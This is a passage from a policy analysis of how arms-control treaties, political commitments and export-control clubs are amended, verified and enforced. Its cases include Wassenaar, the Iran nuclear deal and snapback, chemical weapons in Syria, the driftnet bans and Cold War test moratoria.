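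Russia does not block every change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls. In December 2025 the members updated controls on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed those on some temperature sensors that they no longer considered militarily significant, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The members can maintain existing lists, but they have trouble with new technologies over which they compete.

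The Australia Group also decides by consensus, but it has continued to agree changes, and its silence procedure lets it do so between meetings. In February 2020, about three months after the decision on Novichok agents, it added 24 precursor chemicals to its list, including some used to make those agents. The consensus rule causes few problems because the group does not include Russia and its members want much the same thing.

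### Controls outside the clubs

Governments bypassed the Russian veto by controlling the blocked items nationally. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the EU states that introduced national lists for emerging technologies. These lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so an exporter may need a licence for a machine in one country but not in another. EU law partly makes up for this. A member state can require licences for items on another's list once the European Commission has published it, as the Commission did again in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

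In September 2024 the United States introduced licence requirements for certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other items. To encourage other countries to adopt equivalent rules, it exempted exports to those that had done so. This required no new international group, but the United States decided which countries' rules were equivalent.

The EU then found a way to put blocked items on its common list. EU law allows the Commission to update that list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the clubs. The European Commission (2025) interpreted this to include commitments that EU states had made as Wassenaar members, even though the club had not added the items to its own list, and first used this reading in a September 2025 update. A second update, announced on 14 September 2026, covers some advanced computing chips, as well as equipment for developing and inspecting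 the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking. This update combines decisions that three clubs took in 2025 with additional commitments by EU states, according to the Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

The September 2026 update took effect on 20 November, after the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two months to object. Some of the club decisions in it were therefore almost a year old. Every update to the control list in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) was published two to three months after it was adopted. But European governments can move quickly when they consider a matter urgent. In May 2022, when the Commission removed Russia from the destinations eligible for simplified licensing, it published the change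 the day after adopting it.

Most of these measures control exports, which any government may restrict on its own. A club's list sets a minimum, and members can go further without permission. A ban on developing a technology is harder for one government to tighten alone, because it may fall behind if it restrains its own laboratories and its rivals do not.

### The understanding on chipmaking equipment

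In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over the business that American companies lost. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that China would have needed decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

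In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict China's access to some of their most advanced machines. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (Swanson, 2023) reported at the time that the governments had not announced the agreement. They probably kept it secret to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since details were still open.

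Reaching the understanding took less than four months, but applying it took much longer. The Dutch trade minister described the planned controls to parliament in March 2023. Japan published its own rules at the end of that month, and they took effect in July. Controls on some older Dutch machines did not follow until September 2024. The delay gave buyers a warning. *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, reports that Chinese companies stockpiled these older machines in the meantime. By exposing each silicon wafer several times, they have used such machines to make more advanced chips than a single exposure would allow.

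American policy has since made cooperation harder. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. The Trump administration also used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. SIPRI warns that such bargaining erodes the trust that joint controls depend on, because partners may wonder whether a restriction presented as a security measure will be dropped in the next trade deal.

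Members of Congress want to force US allies to do more. The proposed MATCH Act would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions, and would require it to extend American controls to their equipment if they had not. The main target is ASML, the Dutch company that dominates advanced lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. ASML could also face contradictory orders, because China has given itself the power to prohibit companies operating there from obeying foreign controls that it considers unjustified. The 2023 understanding offers little help in this dispute because there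 is no published text showing what the Dutch promised.

### When one member changes its own reading

A political commitment is easiest to change when one government loosens it for itself. The United States came to see the Missile Technology Control Regime's strong presumption against exporting large drones as a handicap, because China, which is not a member, was selling armed drones to American partners. Washington proposed a looser rule for slower drones, but the members did not reach consensus. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the regime's less restricted category. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed military aircraft.

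The guidelines had not changed, and the other members could only protest. A government can also reinterpret a treaty, but it may meet more resistance. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed tests of space-based systems that earlier administrations had thought it prohibited. Leading senators replied that the Senate had consented to the stricter reading, and Congress refused to fund tests that would violate it. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading. The Senate had never held a comparable vote on the missile guidelines.

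### Decision rules and legal form

| What members want to change | Legal form | How they decide | Can one member stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol limits on listed chemicals | Treaty | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that fails | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Treaty | No objection within 90 days, or a conference decision | No, but it can force a decision by the conference |
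| London Convention annexes | Treaty | Two-thirds vote | No, but it can exempt itself |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Treaty | Majority including all nuclear powers, then ratification | A nuclear power can |
| Wassenaar lists | Political commitment | Consensus | Yes, and Russia does |
| Australia Group lists | Political commitment | Consensus or silence | Yes, but Russia is not a member |

The decision rule and the membership explain this record better than legal form does. Treaties have both the fastest and the slowest procedures in the table, and the two clubs use the same decision rule but have different members.

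Legal form still affects whether a vote binds the governments that lose it. Parties to the ozone treaty are bound by adjustments they voted against, whereas a government that loses a vote on a nonbinding text can say, as Britain did in 1983, that nothing has changed. A club could quickly adopt majority voting, but outvoted members would be free to ignore the result. Clubs may insist on consensus partly because a nonbinding rule is only useful if every member supports it.

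States also choose their decision rules, and they are most willing to be outvoted when the stakes are low or the question is technical. The chemical schedules are the encouraging exception, because Russia, China and the United States all accepted a procedure under which they could be outvoted on a question of weapons, although they had already agreed to give those weapons up. The parties to a ban on superintelligent AI would probably also have to settle first what they were giving up. They could then put the details likely to go out of date, such as limits on the computing power used to train AI, in an annex that they could change by vote. An opt-out like the one Russia used in 1994 would make such an annex easier to accept, but it would let the state most likely to build the technology exempt itself from each new limit.

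## How violations are detected and punished

A vote to tighten a limit achieves little if nobody can tell which states exceed it, or if nobody reacts. In the repeated game above, a higher chance of detection did more than a legal penalty to make states comply. Negotiators don't necessarily need a treaty to get inspectors. Inspectors worked in Iran for years under a document that nobody signed, while the main treaty against biological weapons provides for none.

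### Germ weapons without inspectors

A party to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating may ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not insist on inspections, partly because it thought such weapons had little military use.

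The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. In the early 1970s it also expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

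*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security arrangements and concluded that the lack of verification had undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors would probably have made the Soviet weapons programme harder to hide, but they might not have found it quickly. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can regrow a destroyed stock from a small sample. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than any treaty gives, yet Iraq denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors made progress by tracing supplies, and learned that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of growth medium (food for laboratory bacteria), far more than its hospitals could use.

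The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so Britain, Russia and the United States made a political commitment, in a joint statement of September 1992, to let one another visit biological sites. Some visits took place, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The arrangement collapsed within a few years, once one party no longer wanted visitors.

Negotiators then spent six years on a binding protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about companies' proprietary information. American officials also argued that the inspections would burden honest laboratories without catching a determined cheat.

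### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Governments must declare their weapons and the plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors check the declarations. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, most of which had belonged to Russia and the United States.

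Inspecting declared sites does not reveal what a government left out of its declaration, so the convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection of another's territory. The inspection can begin with 12 hours' notice, and the accused state may not refuse it. No government used this power in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, might face a demand in return, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

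The Syrian case tested both parts of the system. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. Within weeks, American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan to disarm Syria, and Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Security Council made the plan binding. By June 2014, international teams had removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war.

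Assad's government had not declared all its chemical weapons. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions over its earlier uses of them, and five weeks later, in April 2017, its aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. No country has a veto among the convention's parties, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

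Inspectors had identified the Syrian government as the culprit, but the penalty was trivial for a government fighting for survival. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites had been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme, far more than Syria had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention achieved most in Syria when the United States threatened force and Russia wanted a settlement. Later, when Russia was protecting Assad, inspections and a binding Security Council resolution were not enough to make Syria comply.

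### The Iran nuclear deal

The main test of a nonbinding arrangement with strict limits is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. That November, the State Department sent a letter about the deal to Mike Pompeo, a congressman who opposed it. The letter, quoted in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015), describes the deal as unsigned and as neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. The department wrote that the deal's success would depend on "extensive verification measures" and on Iran's understanding that the United States could restore sanctions.

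This political commitment operated alongside binding rules. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its safeguards agreement required it to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and lifted the UN's earlier sanctions. But the resolution did not oblige the United States to lift its own sanctions, which President Obama lifted using waivers that existing American laws allowed. Weybrecht concluded in 2015 that the next president could lawfully withdraw the waivers and repudiate the deal.

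Iran accepted limits on the material and equipment it would need for a bomb. Power reactors commonly use uranium that contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons need about 90 percent. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stock of enriched uranium at 202.8 kilograms for 15 years. Iran also agreed to run only about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant, Natanz, and to stop enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

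Under the nonbinding 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA could monitor Iran's uranium mines and centrifuge workshops as well as its enrichment plants. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the deal's eight participants could decide the dispute by five votes within 24 days, so Iran, Russia and China together could not have blocked access. Many treaties give accused states more protection than this. Iran also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights. The IAEA reported that its inspectors had been able to visit every location they needed to see.

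Iran slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, twice in 2016, and corrected this by sending the excess abroad. In May 2018 the agency's director, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments and described the inspections as "the world's most robust nuclear verification regime" (UN News, *Iran deal represents 'significant verification gain'*, 2018). Critics thought Iran might still be hiding work elsewhere. They gained some support from 2019 onwards, when inspectors found uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces came from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. If so, they are evidence of old concealment rather than of cheating on the limits.

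### The American exit and Iran's response

President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its regional conduct and that many of its limits would expire. He did not have to get approval from Congress, give notice or prove that Iran had breached the deal. The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, after 90 and 180 days, to give companies time to wind down their business.

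The other participants stayed in, but they could not supply the trade that Iran had expected. The United States threatened to bar foreign companies that dealt with Iran from its market and financial system. Large European firms left Iran, although the EU forbade them to obey the American sanctions. Iran's oil exports fell by more than two-thirds within two years. European governments set up a special company to handle payments for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

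Iran kept to its limits for about a year after the United States left the deal, then began to exceed them step by step from mid-2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the deal altogether, including the Additional Protocol. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) reports what inspectors had verified since then.

| Subject | Limit in the 2015 deal | Iran's later conduct |
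|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | Up to 60 percent |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | Almost 50 times as much |
| Centrifuges | About 5,000 of the oldest type at Natanz | Far more, including advanced types |
| Fordow | No enrichment | Enrichment up to 60 percent |
| Inspection | Wide access and constant monitoring | Much less access after February 2021 |

By 2023 American officials thought Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. The restrictions had stopped working once Iran no longer got something in return, as Lipson's account of self-enforcing agreements would predict.

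### The return of UN sanctions

The drafters of the Iran nuclear deal foresaw that Russia or China might veto any punishment of Iran, so Resolution 2231 included a procedure known as snapback. If a participant complained of significant non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* gives the end date of this power as 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

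In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, one of the deal's strongest tools. It failed because nearly all the other Council members held that a state that had left the deal could no longer use its procedures.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran then refused to let inspectors into the bombed plants. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants in the 2015 nuclear deal, started the 30-day clock for restoring UN sanctions. The Security Council did not vote to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

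China, Iran and Russia rejected the return of the sanctions, arguing that the European governments had failed to keep their own side of the deal, and later that Resolution 2231 had expired in October. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the committee meant to oversee the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could refuse to carry them out and prevent the UN from monitoring them. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quotes an American ambassador accusing Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in violation of the restored resolutions.

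Western governments could enforce their own laws without the committee. The EU restored its sanctions within two days, and European companies had to obey them. So the practical effect of a binding worldwide decision depended heavily on which governments were willing to apply it.

### Iran in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April, and on 18 June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding on ending the war. It gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions. The deadline passed without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), and the two sides were exchanging fire again by September.

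On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years. China, Russia and Niger voted against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely and contrasts the vote with the 2006 referral, after which the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed a series of sanctions that Russia and China voted for. Iran was accused of violating the same treaty both times, but relations among the permanent members had changed.

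In November, IAEA inspectors still could not say where Iran's most dangerous material, its uranium enriched to 60 percent, was. They had last verified the stock before the June 2025 attacks, at 440.9 kilograms. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the only site they had inspected since the attacks was Bushehr, a nuclear power station.

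The agency also did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran said it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal, but on 5 December Iran's foreign minister said the June memorandum could still be a basis for talks.

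Even when a treaty gives inspectors a legal right to enter, the host government still has to let them in. Iran ended the extra access it had volunteered under the 2015 deal. The access its safeguards agreement required ended after the bombing, although Iran's legal duty to accept inspections had not lapsed. In August 2022, Russia similarly halted inspections under New START, a treaty limiting U.S. and Russian strategic nuclear weapons.

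### Would a treaty have prevented the exit?

American treaties are not much harder to leave than the deal was, although many opponents of the American withdrawal blamed the deal's weak legal form. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences because he wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and he did not accuse Russia of a serious breach. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued to stop him, but a federal judge dismissed the case. Russia called the decision a mistake and abandoned a separate arms treaty that had not taken effect. But the month before the American exit took effect, it had agreed to a new treaty reducing both sides' deployed warheads.

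The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it, and each could inspect the other's sites for 13 years, until 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. Years of talks did not settle the dispute. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, the treaty ended that August, and within three weeks the American military tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned. The treaty's binding legal form prevented neither the Russian breach nor the American exit, but it did require the United States to give six months' notice and state its reasons.

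After the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran also sued it at the International Court of Justice under a friendship treaty that the two countries had signed in 1955, before the Iranian revolution. On 3 October 2018 the court ordered the United States not to obstruct trade in food, medicine and some aircraft parts. The American government announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

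How long treaties lasted is better evidence in their favour. The missile-defence treaty survived five changes of president and the INF treaty four, while the Iran deal did not survive one. Legal force may explain part of this difference. But the selection problem from the currency studies applies here too, because the Senate had approved the treaties by 88 votes to 2 and 93 to 5, and agreements with that much support in both parties would probably have lasted longer in any form.

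A treaty with Iran would have needed the votes of 67 senators, and in September 2015 only 42 sided with Obama in the main vote on the deal. So the realistic alternative to a political commitment was no agreement.

American domestic law might have been a stronger obstacle than a treaty. If Congress had repealed the sanctions laws, a new president could not have restored those sanctions by letting a waiver expire, although emergency powers would have allowed others. Congress can also restrict withdrawal. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Such a law may still be challenged in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) calls the debate over Congress's role in ending treaties "historical and largely unresolved".

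### Driftnets and the power of a large market

American sanctions drove European companies out of Iran although their own governments wanted them to stay. A country with a large market can also use it to enforce a nonbinding rule. The clearest example concerns driftnets, which hang in the sea like curtains and entangle whatever swims into them. In the 1980s several hundred boats from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used nets up to 50 kilometres long to catch squid and tuna in the North Pacific. The nets also killed many dolphins, seabirds, sharks and turtles, and American fishermen accused the crews of taking salmon that had spawned in American rivers.

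In December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution calling for a worldwide moratorium on large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of 1992. Taiwan is not a UN member, so it had no vote.

The United States enforced the ban on high-seas driftnets through its own laws. Under a 1987 law, countries that refused to cooperate in monitoring driftnets already risked restrictions on their fish exports to the United States. The High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act of November 1992 denies driftnet vessels access to American ports and requires the government to identify the countries whose boats still use the nets. If a country does not agree to stop after consultations, the president must ban imports of its fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment. If that fails, the president may extend the import ban to other goods.

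Japan agreed to comply in November 1991, shortly before the General Assembly voted, and South Korea and Taiwan followed. Their high-seas driftnet fleets stopped fishing around the deadline. The rule was demanding because it closed a profitable industry within about a year, and few arms control treaties have required as much so quickly.

Compliance was less complete in the Mediterranean, where Italian boats continued to use long driftnets. In the mid-1990s American environmental groups sued the US government to make it apply the 1992 law, and Italy then promised to convert its fleet. The European Union had banned large driftnets in binding law, and from 2002 it banned driftnets of any length for tuna and swordfish. Illegal fishing persisted, and in 2009 the EU's highest court ruled against France and Italy for failing to control it. Morocco did not ban the nets until about 2010. The binding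 EU rules, which a court could enforce, took longer to work in the Mediterranean than the nonbinding moratorium had taken in the Pacific.

Some illegal boats also remained in the North Pacific, many of them Chinese or of uncertain nationality. A 1993 memorandum between China and the United States let Chinese officers sail on American patrol ships and board suspected Chinese vessels. In June 2018 such a patrol stopped the *Run Da*, a Chinese boat carrying about 80 tons of salmon and using nets roughly nine kilometres long. The patrol handed the boat over to the Chinese coast guard.

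Several things made the driftnet ban easy to enforce. Patrol aircraft can see boats and long nets on the open sea, and the owners have to land and sell the catch. American fishermen wanted the ban, so punishing a foreign fleet had political benefits in Washington. Cheating yielded only squid or salmon, while Japanese and Korean exporters had far more to lose in the American market. A secret project to build a weapon or an AI system might produce nothing that has to be brought to market, which would make it harder to detect.

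The method also requires a government strong enough to punish others and willing to keep the rule. Nobody could have used it in the same way against the United States. It can also conflict with trade law. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, found against an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, though its report never became binding. A government whose exports were banned for breaking a nonbinding rule could argue that only the ban was illegal, whereas breaking a treaty might justify the ban as a countermeasure.

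### What each form allows after a breach

The legal differences after a breach are real, but narrower than they first appear.

| Form | Ending one's own restraint | Sanctions | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | After a material breach, usually with notice | Any lawful measure, and countermeasures | The treaty often sets out how to report a breach |
| Political commitment | At once, unless the text requires notice | Any lawful measure | Any state can report a threat to peace, and a separate resolution can add a procedure |
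| Export-control club | At once, but members cannot expel a state without its consent | Refusing licences, and any other lawful measure | Any state can report a threat to peace |
| Tacit norm | At once | Any lawful measure | Any state can report a threat to peace |

Suspending commitments in response to a violation works better under some agreements than others. Iran could respond to the loss of sanctions relief by enriching more uranium. When Syria used sarin, no other party to the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted to respond by making chemical weapons. The most they could suspend was Syria's privileges under the convention.

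Sanctions have caused serious economic harm in several cases, but they have worked best when the demand was achievable and the promise to lift them was credible. The sanctions of 2010 to 2013, which combined UN measures with American and European restrictions on oil and banking, helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 deal. The sanctions Trump restored in 2018 did more economic damage but were followed by more enrichment. One likely reason is that the United States had withdrawn relief while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

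The Security Council can bind every state, including those outside the agreement, but a treaty right to complain to it may achieve little. In 2022 Russia made the first formal complaint to the Council under the Biological Weapons Convention, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Few other governments found the accusation credible, but any of the five permanent members could also veto an investigation into a well-founded complaint against itself. The snapback mechanism in the Iran nuclear deal let a permanent member use its veto to restore sanctions rather than block them, but the permanent members had accepted this only for sanctions on a country that was not one of them.

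The legality of using force does not depend on whether an arrangement is binding. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and breaking a treaty does not by itself create another exception. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council unanimously condemned the attack. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018 without authorisation. The Arms Control Association considers the attacks on Iran illegal too.

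The bombing of Iran also shows that force can weaken verification. It destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which sanctions had never done. But inspectors could still measure the 60 percent uranium on the eve of the attacks, while in November 2026 they were asking for access because vehicles were moving near the tunnels where Iran was thought to be storing it, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). That month Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports. The treaty allows Iran to leave with three months' notice, and leaving would end its legal duty to let the inspectors back in.

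## Pledges between rivals with no treaty in force

The nuclear powers have several times limited their own weapons when no treaty obliged them to, either because one had lapsed or because they had never managed to conclude one. These pledges gave nobody a right to inspect, so each government relied on its own satellites, seismometers and spies to monitor its rivals, and on its ability to resume what it had stopped.

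### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both were about to begin their own test series and went ahead with them. That August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva, as long as the Soviet Union also stopped. Britain joined the offer. All three governments hurried to finish their tests, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in the first days of November, after the deadline. None of them then tested for 34 months.

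No document recorded what the Soviet Union and the Western powers had promised. In August 1959 the Soviet Union said it would not resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did. At the end of that year Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but said he would give notice first.

Neither side could hide a test in the atmosphere, because aircraft could collect the radioactive debris thousands of kilometres away. Small underground tests were harder to detect. In 1959 American physicists calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, would produce much weaker seismic waves. The moratorium also did not define what counted as a test. In 1960 and 1961 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory secretly ran about 35 safety experiments, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, and American officials decided that these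 were not tests.

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note objecting, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August and tested on 1 September. It blamed Western policy and pointed to France, which had never joined the moratorium and had been testing in the Sahara since 1960. In about two months, the Soviet Union set off more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever, at roughly 50 megatons.

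After the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States tested underground within two weeks but did not begin a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union had been preparing during the moratorium, while the American test organisation ran down. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that his country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In June 1963 he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. This was also an uninspected moratorium, but it covered only tests that everyone could detect. The treaty banning such tests followed within two months.

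### SALT II

The 1972 SALT interim agreement on missiles expired in October 1977, before its successor was ready. Washington and Moscow each announced that they would keep to the old limits while they negotiated. Carter and Brezhnev signed the successor, SALT II, in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place.

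Ronald Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" during his presidential campaign. In May 1982 he nevertheless said the United States would not undercut the existing agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Moscow took a similar position.

Both sides could count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, and the unratified text set the rules for counting them. For example, if a type of missile had ever flown with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The two governments had also exchanged figures for their forces when they signed.

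As Downs and colleagues found, the limits left both arsenals plenty of room to grow, but complying still required some sacrifices. In 1985, when a new submarine was about to take the United States over the limit of 1,200 ballistic missiles with multiple warheads, Reagan decided to dismantle an older one to stay within it. The Soviet Union also removed older missiles as it deployed new ones. But it never made the cut from about 2,500 missiles and bombers to 2,250 that the treaty would have required if it had taken effect.

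The two governments argued about other provisions. Washington accused Moscow of testing a second new type of land-based missile, when the treaty allowed only one, and of encrypting the radio signals that missiles send during test flights. Moscow replied that the missile was a permitted update of an old one.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In 1976 both governments had promised to respect the limit while the treaty awaited ratification. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* says the treaty was stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, and many seismologists thought this method exaggerated them because the rock under the Soviet test site carried the waves unusually well. In 1988 each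 side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits. That November it exceeded one of them by deploying another bomber armed with cruise missiles. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985, so the informal pledge outlasted the treaty's term by almost a year. The Soviet Union said it would stay within the limits for the time being. The breach did not set off an arms race, and in 1987 the two governments signed the INF Treaty.

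### The tactical withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield or for war at sea. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin went further, promising among other things to destroy half of Russia's nuclear bombs and missiles for tactical aircraft.

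Bush reported in July 1992 that the American withdrawal was complete. By then, all Soviet tactical warheads had left Ukraine and the other republics for Russia. The START treaty on long-range weapons, by comparison, had taken nine years to negotiate.

Both leaders were giving up weapons they had little use for. Nuclear artillery had made sense for a war in a divided Germany, but Germany had reunited in 1990. Soviet commanders also feared losing control of warheads scattered across republics that were breaking away.

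Outsiders could not check much of this, because a warhead fits in a truck and the two governments exchanged no figures to count reductions from. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from about 13,000 warheads to more than 20,000. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, puts the present number at about 1,794, with low confidence. In March 2026 the American military gave an upper limit of 2,000. Russia has therefore almost certainly got rid of most of the weapons, although many were ageing and would have needed replacing.

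Since the 2000s, American officials have accused Russia of keeping ground-force nuclear warheads that it had promised to eliminate. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has supplied Belarus with missile launchers that can fire nuclear weapons. Russia also appears to have nearly finished a storage site there, though as of March 2026 there was no conclusive public evidence that any warheads had arrived.

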